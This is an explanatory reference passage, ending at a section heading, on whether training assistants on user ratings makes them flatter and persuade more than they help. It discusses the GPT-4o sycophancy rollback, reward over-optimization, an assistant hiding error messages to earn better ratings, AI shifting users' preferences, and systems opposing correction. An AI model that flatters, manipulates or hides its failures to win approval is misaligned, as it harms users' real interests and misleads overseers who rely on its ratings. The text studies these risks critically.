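# Whether More Persuasive AI Assistants Widen the Gap Between Reported and Real Satisfaction

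## Reported satisfaction, real satisfaction and how ratings train an assistant

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on what people think of their answers. Paid annotators compare responses, users leave a thumbs-up or an emoji, and companies track who comes back. Most of this data records people's reactions within minutes of reading an answer, and people can like an answer that doesn't help them. Researchers disagree about whether the gap between reported and real satisfaction will grow as assistants become more capable, and in particular more persuasive.

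Suppose a project manager asks an assistant whether she should leave a salaried job to work freelance. The assistant says that her plan is strong and her instincts are good, but doesn't mention that she has no clients lined up and only ten weeks of savings. She feels decided and gives the chat five stars. Three months later the savings are gone and she is applying for jobs that pay less than the one she left. The company that runs the assistant has her rating but no record of what happened afterward. This kind of use is common enough. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to bring ChatGPT deeply personal questions, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

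*Reported satisfaction* is what a user says or signals about an assistant or about their own life, such as a thumbs-up, a survey score or a stated level of life satisfaction. *Real satisfaction* is how well things go for the user. Evidence of it includes outcomes and the judgment the user would make later, informed and free of the assistant's influence. The *gap* is reported minus real satisfaction, on a common scale.

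Not all of the project manager's gap between reported and real satisfaction comes from the assistant. She may have been too hopeful about freelancing before the chat, and a sudden downturn in her industry could have made a good plan fail. *Empty satisfaction* is only the part of a user's reported satisfaction that comes from the assistant's influence on their judgment and has no matching benefit. Estimating it in her case would require knowing how she would have rated a candid answer and how she would have fared after getting one.

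Philosophers disagree about what real satisfaction consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the usual division into hedonism (the balance of pleasure over pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (goods such as friendship or accomplishment, which count whether or not one wants them). Reported and real satisfaction can differ under any of these theories. A pleasant chat can lead to ten unpleasant weeks, a user can wrongly believe that she is getting what she wants, and a contented person can be losing touch with her friends. A gap is hardest to show if, as many positive psychologists assume, a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it, since psychologists measure such contentment largely by asking. Even then, a star rating at the end of a chat doesn't measure contentment with a whole life, and one evening's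 contentment may not last.

### From a rating to a model

Training usually begins with a person comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such comparisons to build chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they found them. The characters are meant for entertainment and company, so their goal differs from a general assistant's, but the report documents the whole production cycle in unusual detail.

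Developers then train a *reward model* on the choices. This is a second language model that gives any answer a single score, and developers fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will pick:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Annotators should be equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores. They should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. The scores represent only these predicted choices. If annotators tend to pick the reply that praises the freelance plan, such replies get high scores, and the procedure uses no information about what happened after the choice.

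Annotators' choices between replies are also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. Their trained reward models matched the human choice about 71% of the time where all three annotators agreed. When compared with one annotator picked at random, the models matched only about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant's own model (the *policy*) writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far training has moved a model's answers from those of its starting version. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, has the policy write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Large developers rely on more than one score. OpenAI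 says the factors it considers include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behavior and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the resulting behavior.

Signals from live users can also enter at this stage. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users did so for roughly one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the heart, then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

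The larger weight also had unintended effects. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends warmly, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn. The heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Helpfulness scores, which came from another reward model that the team trained on annotators' choices, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. These drops are hard to reconcile with the team's claim to have maintained helpfulness. The experiment therefore shows that training for users' hearts can lower a score based on annotators' choices, but not whether training for either kind of approval benefits the people using the assistant.

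Companies differ in how far they trust such signals. Nie and colleagues judged live reactions too noisy to guide training directly and used predictions of a thumbs-up or a continued conversation only to select training examples. OpenAI appears to have gone further. The Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that the company trained GPT-4o largely on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to the newspaper, early versions that leaned heavily on these signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" in a memo. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took the phrase to mean a push for engagement even if that meant flattering users, an inference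 that goes beyond the memo's wording.

Ratings can also shape an assistant whose training uses no user signals. Before releasing a new version, a company usually runs an *A/B test*, in which it randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares the two groups' ratings and usage. If it ships only the versions that win, it is selecting for whatever raises those numbers. Nie and colleagues ran each test for seven days and measured *breadth*, how regularly users engaged, and *depth*, how much they engaged if they engaged at all. Seven of eight releases beat the previous version, by up to 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth. If the project manager had been in a seven-day test, it would have ended nine weeks before her money ran out.

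Retention, the share of users who are still active some time later, covers a slightly longer period. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and continued use is still a signal from the user that doesn't directly measure how their life has changed.

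In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o combined these routes. OpenAI had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its later analysis, it blamed several changes that together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback, which can sometimes favor more agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

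### Goodhart's law and what it means for a gap to widen

The general principle behind these cases is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this to training. The *proxy reward* is the score that training pushes up, and the *gold reward* is the true standard that the score stands in for. *Over-optimization* means pushing the proxy so far that the gold reward stops rising and then falls, as it did in the paper's experiments.

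A chatbot company can use a reward model as a proxy for engagement, and engagement as a proxy for users' wellbeing. When Meta tested the twelfth version of its characters on prompts from live users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for earlier successful versions. Yet breadth of engagement barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team caught the problem because it measured engagement separately in an A/B test, and it later treated reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning. If engagement had risen while users' wellbeing fell, the same test would have counted the release as a success.

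"The gap widens" can mean several things, each with different consequences. The invented figures below give reported and real satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for five versions of an assistant. In this example, the whole gap is empty satisfaction, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Version | Reported | Real | Gap | Empty share of the latest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | – |
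| 2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 150% |

From version 1 to version 3, only *the absolute gap grows*. Users are better off with each release, and a company that relies on its ratings overstates its progress by a constant proportion. At version 4, *the empty share of each reported gain grows*. Users still benefit, but a reported gain of one point contains only 0.4 points of real improvement, so the ratings are a much worse guide to which changes are worth making. At version 5, *real satisfaction falls while reports rise*. The empty share passes 100% because the assistant's influence accounts for the whole reported gain and also hides a loss.

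As long as reports are rising, any empty share above zero widens the absolute gap, so evidence of a wider gap does not show that the share is growing, still less that users are being harmed. A simple model that Gao and colleagues discuss makes the point. Let the proxy score be the true benefit X plus independent noise Z, which here can stand for anything that moves a rating without moving the user's life. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, then

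expected true benefit = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true benefit, each extra point of rating brings 0.8 points of benefit on average. Push the rating as high as you like and the gap keeps growing, while the share stays at 20% and real satisfaction never falls. The gold reward in the experiments did fall in the end, so Gao and colleagues concluded that their noise broke the model's assumptions or that some other kind of Goodhart effect was also at work.

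The three meanings also differ in how hard they are to test. Measuring the absolute gap or the empty share requires a common scale, and there is no natural way to convert thumbs-up counts into income or health. One way around this is to ask users the same question twice, once on the day they get the advice and once as a *delayed rating*, after its consequences are known. A fall in real satisfaction while reported satisfaction rises is easier to test, because it requires only the direction of each change. A trial can show this pattern by finding that users rate one assistant higher but do worse with it, even if ratings and outcomes are measured in different units.

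Researchers and commentators hold three broad positions on whether more capable assistants will widen the gap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will favor goals that are easy to measure, such as reported life satisfaction, over harder ones, such as helping someone live a good life, so the gap will widen as capability grows. Others expect users and markets to expose empty satisfaction, because people whose lives do not improve eventually notice, complain or switch to a competitor. A third group thinks the training target matters more than capability, so a powerful assistant trained on how users fare months later may open a smaller gap than a weak one trained to win their approval.

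## The argument that capability widens the gap

Christiano's argument starts from two ways of pursuing a goal. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and repeat the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for what will persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. *What failure looks like* gives several such pairs, including increasing reported life satisfaction versus helping people live good lives, reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and making someone feel less uncertain versus adding to their knowledge.

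Measurable goals are already easier to reach than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to "widen the gap" because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well. Trial and error needs a score soon after each attempt. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, so it can guide millions of trials, while the effect of career advice may take years to appear.

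Christiano describes a gap between the ability to raise a measure and the ability to achieve what the measure stands for. It becomes a gap between reported and real satisfaction only if developers use their ability to raise reported satisfaction and improving people's lives isn't the easiest way to raise it.

Christiano concedes that repairs will work for a while, as people notice when a proxy goes wrong, improve it and restrict the worst abuses. Many people really will be getting richer in the meantime. He expects this to fail when the whole system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct. Correction will then also depend on trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure. He gives no date or threshold for this, so ten years of successful repairs would not refute him. He also assumes that developers have not solved *intent alignment*, the problem of building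 AI that tries to do what its operators want.

### Four premises

Christiano wrote about whole societies, with corporations, police forces and legislatures as his examples. Applied to a chat assistant, the argument needs four premises:

1. Ratings are a target: developers train or select assistants partly for what users report.
2. An assistant can move a user's judgment inside the conversation.
3. A life improves only through action, time and resources outside the conversation.
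4. Greater capability lowers the cost of moving a judgment faster than it lowers the cost of improving a life.

If all four hold, a growing share of each rise in ratings will come from influence on users' judgment. In a few sentences, an assistant can make the project manager feel ready to go freelance, but finding three clients will take her weeks of work and some luck, however good the advice is.

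The premises about ratings, judgments and relative costs are empirical. Companies' training and release practices already support the claim that ratings are a target, but aiming at ratings does harm only when they reward the wrong answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when that happens for a user who holds a false belief. If training pushes only lightly on the reward model's score, then approximately

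change in rate of agreement = β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

where β is the strength of the push and p is the chance that the starting model agrees with the user's mistake. Training makes the assistant more sycophantic if the reward model prefers agreement, and less sycophantic if it prefers correction.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the team used best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose on those prompts as n increased and fell on the others. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore made answers more accurate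 on most prompts.

The factor p(1 − p) also complicates the link with capability. With the same difference in scores, a model that starts out agreeing half the time shifts about 13 times as much as one that agrees 2% of the time. A model that knows the facts well should therefore shift less, although Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. This protection is weaker for personal advice, because a model can rarely be sure that a freelance plan will fail.

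An assistant's manner affects users' judgments. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users gave lower ratings to the assistant that best resisted pressure to abandon correct answers, though the quality of users' finished writing did not differ significantly across assistants.

The premise that lives improve only outside the conversation is closer to a definition, and it is too strong. A conversation can console someone or explain a diagnosis, and a hedonist would count the pleasure of an entertaining chat as a benefit in itself. It is more plausible that in matters such as work, health and money, most of the benefit comes later and depends on many things besides the assistant. The premise fits companion characters worst, because conversation is most of what they offer.

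The argument depends most on the claim that, as models become more capable, persuading users gets easier faster than helping them does. In its favor, a conversation gives quick feedback and involves only one other person, while changing someone's life is limited by shortages of time and money that a more capable assistant can't simply remove. On the other side, the capability that makes a model persuasive also helps it find a bug or explain a contract, and an assistant that can install software or complete a form does some of the work outside the conversation itself. Tests of persuasion don't settle the matter. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) found that some of them rank models much as general capability does, but that different methods disagree about which models are persuasive. Even a consistent link between capability and persuasion would not show how fast helping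 gets easier.

### A model of divided effort

The following toy model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an assistant has one unit of effort for each conversation. A share x goes to persuading the user that things are going well, and the remaining 1 − x goes to helping. Then

real satisfaction = a√(1 − x)

empty satisfaction = b√x

reported satisfaction = a√(1 − x) + b√x

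The yields a and b measure how much the assistant gets from each kind of effort. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first bit of flattery or help does more than the last. Training rewards only the reported total. At the split that maximizes it, shifting a little effort either way makes no difference, which means that the marginal returns are equal:

a / (2√(1 − x)) = b / (2√x)

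Rearranging gives √x / √(1 − x) = b/a. Squaring both sides and solving for x gives

x = b² / (a² + b²)

Real satisfaction is then a² / √(a² + b²), and the gap is b² / √(a² + b²). The gap as a share of reported satisfaction equals x, the share of effort that goes to persuasion. Shifting a little effort to persuasion always raises reported satisfaction, however small b is, because the first bit of effort has a very high return.

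| Assistant | a | b | Reported | Real | Gap | Empty share of whole report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Twice as good at both | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Persuasion catches up with help | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 50% |
| Only persuasion improves | 1 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 69% |

The assistant that is twice as good at both helping and persuading has twice the starting version's gap between reported and real satisfaction, but its users are also twice as well off, so only the absolute gap grows. When persuasion catches up with help, users are still better off than with the starting version, but about 83% of the gain in reported satisfaction is empty, with no matching gain in real satisfaction. In this case, the empty share of each reported gain grows. When only persuasion improves, reported satisfaction rises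 by 61% while real satisfaction falls by 38%, because training has moved effort away from help.

It takes more than a small advantage in persuasion to make users worse off. For small changes, if s is the empty share of the report, then

growth in real satisfaction = (1 + s) × growth in a − s × growth in b

with each growth rate in percent. Real satisfaction falls only if b grows more than 1 + 1/s times as fast as a. From the starting version, persuasion has to improve six times as fast as help. Once half of the report is empty, three times as fast is enough. The premise about relative costs therefore implies a rising empty share but doesn't by itself imply harm, and harm becomes easier to produce the further the process has gone.

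Giving the assistant more effort at the same yields doesn't change the empty share. Raising effort from one unit to four doubles both real satisfaction and the gap. The model also understates the harm persuasion can do, since persuasion in it only crowds out help. A persuasive assistant could talk someone out of a good job, leaving her worse off than if she had never asked. The model leaves out users who notice that their satisfaction is empty and lower their ratings.

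### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage an AI does when its objective omits something people value. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective. Because the attributes share a limit, raising one far enough means lowering another.

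Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, full optimization pushes those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own run, total value rose at first, then leveled off and fell. It ended below its starting point whichever pair of attributes the objective included.

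Their main theorem covers any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute. Enough optimization drives the person's total value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

For an assistant, the named attribute could be the user's rating, and the omitted ones her savings, her friendships and her time. How well the theorem fits depends on how much the assistant can affect these omitted attributes. A recipe chatbot has little power over anyone's savings, while one that people consult about every large decision has a lot. The theorem also assumes that the objective doesn't depend on the attributes it omits. Ratings do depend on them to some extent, since a user who has lost her savings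 may rate the next piece of advice more harshly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how results change as an agent becomes more capable while its objective stays fixed and scores only outcomes, not the actions leading to them. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior does little harm, the right amount of capability produces valuable results, and a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. Designers can convey only limited information about what people want, and a very capable agent finds extreme outcomes that score well but that this information doesn't rule out.

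This follows the same pattern as Christiano's forecast, with real gains first and losses later. But the proof concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for its objective. It also assumes that fully optimizing for an arbitrary goal would leave people far worse off than they are today. Chat assistants are far from being such agents, and the result does not show where their gains would turn into losses.

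### When the assistant can change the judge

In these results, people's values stay the same while the world changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models an AI that can change how a person evaluates things by altering their preferences, beliefs or mood. This is directly relevant to the premise that an assistant can change a person's judgment.

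The simplest example from Carroll and colleagues has a user called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure counts as −100, but it also turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's evaluation at each moment, converting him always earns more than doing nothing over three or more steps. If the reward is his evaluation at the end, converting him earns more even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard training from human feedback most resembles the second version, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Training might then favor flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts.

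Their theorem gives a general condition for the version with moment-by-moment evaluations. It applies to a person with two possible ways of evaluating things, where influence permanently moves them from one to the other. If the person can, on average, be more satisfied by their new standards after influence than they could ever be by their original standards without it, then every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon involves influence.

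The theorem applies to a finite, deterministic world with an optimal planner. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows the person's evaluations and how they change, and that it has a "do nothing" option to measure influence against. Their toy examples use no human data. The examples show that an incentive to influence people can exist, but not how often real training leads an AI to act on it.

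Carroll and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the idea of real satisfaction. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well, and it learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to the plan. She ends up eating unhealthily and is truly satisfied. Defining real satisfaction as a judgment free of the assistant's influence gives priority to what Alice wanted earlier. Yet people go to teachers and therapists partly to change how they see things, and Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome influence as well as manipulation. They compared eight ways of choosing whose evaluation should count. All of them either rewarded some undesirable influence or were so cautious that the AI should often do nothing.

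An assistant can also raise its ratings by controlling what a user sees, without changing what she values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who assumes that no error message means success prefers the run with the hidden error, so training rewards hiding it. The paper defines an *overestimation error* as the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, which is the gap for a single task. Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such partial views produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices real performance to look good, or both.

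The project manager is in a similar position, since she rates the advice before the next ten weeks have happened. The proof assumes that the rater makes unlimited comparisons and doesn't know how the assistant behaves. If the rater knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, she would correct for the flattering view and the discrepancy would disappear.

### How long repairs can keep up

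Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also make Christiano's concession more precise. In their model, the person replaces the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes still matter more than others and the AI does not waste resources, does not obstruct the updates, and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Companies react fast enough to problems that show up quickly, as when OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Harm that takes months to appear could continue through several releases before anyone adjusts the objective.

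Christiano's post says little about why repairs would eventually stop. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggested five reasons:

- companies that give up a profitable proxy fall behind their competitors;
- people who profit from the proxy resist regulation;
- nobody can tell whether things are going badly;
- society comes to depend on the systems;
- the systems themselves oppose correction.

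Clarke thought that only dependence and opposition could make the problem permanent, while the others would delay a solution. But competition and ambiguity are the most relevant to user ratings in the near term. A company's clearest numbers are the ones it optimizes, so they will probably be rising while people argue about whether anything is wrong.

In the comments on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also gave more weight to dependence and opposition. But he questioned Clarke's example of biased algorithms directing police patrols, suggesting that people might on reflection prefer a cheap system that pursues a crude measure to the human practice it replaces. Clarke agreed that this could happen. An assistant with inflated ratings can likewise leave its users better off than they would be with no assistant.

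## The argument that users and markets catch empty satisfaction

The model of divided effort leaves out users who notice that their satisfaction was empty. People who expect markets to correct the problem put the most weight on these users. A company earns almost nothing directly from a five-star rating. It earns money when people renew a subscription, come back the next day or recommend the product to a colleague, and by then many of them know how the advice turned out. The project manager who lost her savings can cancel, warn her friends and take her next question to another assistant. If enough users react like this, flattery loses a company money, and Christiano's *What failure looks like* is wrong to forecast that profit will eventually come mostly from things like manipulating consumers.

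Renewals also weaken Christiano's point about feedback. He expects trial and error to favor whatever developers can measure quickly. Renewals come months later than ratings, but a company can count them just as easily, and they carry some information about consequences. Not every user has to be alert, because a reviewer who puts the same question to five assistants can inform thousands of people who would have noticed nothing themselves. Capable assistants may also make checking easier, since a user can paste one assistant's advice into a rival product and ask what is wrong with it.

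Economists worked out decades ago that whether buyers can hold sellers to account in this way depends largely on what they can find out about a product, and when.

### Goods that buyers can and cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search qualities*, which a buyer can judge before paying, from *experience qualities*, which she can judge only by using the product. In *Advertising as Information* (1974) he gave the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. A shop gains little by lying about a dress's style, because the customer sees the dress before she buys it. If she is misled about the taste of tuna, she can mainly respond by choosing a different brand next time.

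Nelson thought this power was enough to make some advertising believable. Buyers can trust the claim that Pepto-Bismol treats upset stomachs, because a firm that attracts people with upset stomachs does best by selling them something that works. They learn nothing from the claim that it is the most soothing remedy, because its makers would gain from saying so even if it were the least soothing. By the same reasoning, users can believe a company that says its assistant writes Python, but they learn little from its claim that the assistant gives wise advice.

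Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a category of goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, which economists call *credence goods*. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey of the field, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), uses car repair as a standard example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only a small adjustment, the car runs and the customer can't tell that the replacement was unnecessary.

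An assistant's work includes all three kinds:

| Task | What the user can check | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A script that renames files | She can test it on copies before relying on it | Search |
| A restaurant tip | She finds out by eating there | Experience |
| Advice on leaving a job | She sees what happened, but not what would have happened otherwise | Credence |

Economists now mostly treat search, experience and credence goods as points on a continuum, and a single answer can have qualities of each. A script may pass every test its user thinks of and still contain a security hole that nobody finds for years. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's paper on credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use, lists computer specialists alongside doctors in its title.

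Life advice is harder to judge than a car repair in one respect. The mechanic's customer at least learns whether the car runs, but the project manager can't tell from the success or failure of the business whether the advice was good.

Markets for credence goods seem to leave customers paying for things they don't need, even though sellers such as garages and surgeons depend on their reputations. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That comparison is only suggestive, because doctors may avoid surgery for reasons other than inside knowledge. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey that found more than half of car repairs unnecessary.

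Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that competition can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it makes sense for the same expert to diagnose and treat the problem, and if customers can either verify the service they got or rely on a liability rule against inadequate treatment. A user can verify what an assistant told her by rereading its advice, but rereading won't show her whether she needed to hear something else. She would also struggle to prove that a few encouraging sentences caused her loss.

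### When deceiving a repeat customer pays

Four quantities make the market argument more exact. Let m be the normal profit a company makes from a user each month, and g the extra profit it makes from empty satisfaction. The discount factor D is what a dollar earned next month is worth to the company today. The detection rate q is the chance each month that the user notices her satisfaction was empty and leaves.

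An honest company earns m every month, which is worth

m + Dm + D²m + … = m / (1 − D)

A company that deceives its users earns m + g in each month, but it keeps a user from one month to the next only with probability 1 − q. Its earnings are worth

(m + g) / (1 − D(1 − q))

Deceiving pays if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

g/m > Dq / (1 − D)

The table gives the threshold that g/m must exceed.

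| Discount factor D | q = 0.50 | q = 0.10 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

With D at 0.95 and a 10% chance of detection each month, flattery has to nearly triple the normal profit to be worthwhile. At a 1% chance, a 19% increase is enough. Deception becomes worthwhile at a much smaller gain for a company in a hurry for revenue, with a low D, than for one that plans to keep its users for decades.

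The detection rate is high for broken scripts and low for bad career advice, so the same company could have good commercial reasons to be honest about code and flattering about careers. But users may let their experience with one affect their trust in the other. Someone who finds out that her assistant misled her about her job may stop trusting its code, which would make the company more careful about both. Someone whose scripts always run, however, may assume the career advice is sound too, which lowers the detection rate for that advice.

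Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a forerunner of his 1983 article on the subject, reached an equivalent condition from the price side. In his model a firm with a good reputation can always cut quality, sell at the old price until buyers find out and then leave the market. He called this the "fly-by-night" strategy. Buyers can prevent it only by paying more than the product costs to make, so that the firm has a stream of future profit to lose. The margin has to be at least

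margin = (r / chance of detection) × saving from cutting quality

where r is the interest rate per period and D = 1/(1 + r).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful assistant costs $10 a month to run and a careless one costs $6. If D is 0.95 and users detect the difference 10% of the time, honesty becomes more profitable at a price of about $12. If they detect it 1% of the time, the price has to be about $31. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, likewise found that a higher price can keep a seller to its promises when buyers can only threaten to go elsewhere.

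Competition can therefore both reduce and increase the temptation to deceive. Rival products give a disappointed user somewhere to go, but a price war shrinks m, so the company loses less when she leaves. Many people use assistants without paying, and a company that earns a few cents from each of them has only those cents to lose. Shapiro found that a minimum quality standard helps, because a firm that can't cut quality as far saves less by cheating. In the example above, a rule that raised the cost of the careless assistant from $6 to $8 would halve the margin needed to keep the company honest.

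Slow consequences also weaken market discipline. Shapiro showed that a long delay before buyers observe quality works like a higher interest rate. In the repeat-custom model, with D at 0.95 and q at 0.10, the threshold falls from 1.9 to about 0.6 if users cannot notice anything until the end of the twelfth month.

A persuasive assistant may raise g by keeping people chatting longer or talking them into a more expensive plan. It may also lower q by influencing how users explain what went wrong. If the project manager goes back to the assistant after her savings run out, it can tell her that the market turned and that her courage will be rewarded. She may then renew her subscription, and the company will count her as a satisfied customer.

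For a given m and D, whether deception is more profitable than honesty depends only on the ratio g/q. With D at 0.95, deception is more profitable when g/q exceeds 19m. Suppose g is half of m and q is 0.10, so the ratio is 5m, well below that threshold. If persuasion either doubles g or halves q, the ratio rises to 10m and honesty is still more profitable. If it does both, the ratio rises to 20m and deception becomes more profitable. Modest gains in persuasion can therefore make deception the more profitable choice in a market that looked safe, because they raise g and lower q at the same time.

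Other effects of greater capability favor honesty. A more helpful assistant is worth more to its users, so m rises and the company has more to lose. Rival assistants that can check each other's advice raise q. The theory doesn't determine which of these changes is larger, and it assumes that users who leave do so because they have noticed something. According to Nelson, the best strategy for a buyer of experience goods is to try a few brands and stay with the best. If users try three assistants and stay with the one that made them feel most capable, repeat business rewards empty satisfaction.

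### Dantzig's diet

LessWrong user Grue_Slinky gives a historical version of the market argument in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019). In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. He later collected careful food data, used the algorithm to plan his own diet, and told his wife he would eat whatever diet the IBM 701 computer produced. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and settled on a common-sense diet.

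Grue_Slinky concludes that people apply a new method widely, quickly find the problems it doesn't solve and stop using it for those, usually without much harm. People did not forget love or justice when computers spread, even though nobody could compute them. On this view, Christiano would have to explain why machine learning should be different.

Grue_Slinky also objected that there was little sign of the failure Christiano describes, although companies had already put a lot of machine learning to use by the end of the 2010s. The post's other question was why the line between easy and hard measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for huge datasets or its poor grasp of causes. Grue_Slinky did not claim that any of these objections was decisive. The objection about the lack of evidence now looks weakest, since OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic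 GPT-4o update in 2025 is at least a small example of the failure, though also of a quick repair.

Dantzig was unusually well placed to catch the error because he could see that the diet was absurd before he ate any of it. In Nelson's terms, he was judging a search quality. A diet that looked sensible but lacked some nutrient might have harmed him for years before he suspected it. Bad life advice is more like that kind of diet, because "Your instincts are good" sounds as reasonable at the time as good advice does.

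Dantzig's computer also couldn't argue with him. One commenter on the post pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people were free to ignore, while later systems act in the world and make subtler mistakes. That distinction matters little here, because a chat assistant mostly makes recommendations too. It matters more that an assistant can defend its recommendation. Reading the printout didn't change Dantzig's common sense, but a user who doubts her assistant's advice may raise those doubts with the assistant itself.

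Dantzig's repairs didn't work either. Each time he ruled out one absurd food, the program produced another. He escaped the problem because he could drop the method without losing anything. A company whose training and release decisions depend on user ratings would find that much harder.

### Why competitors may keep quiet

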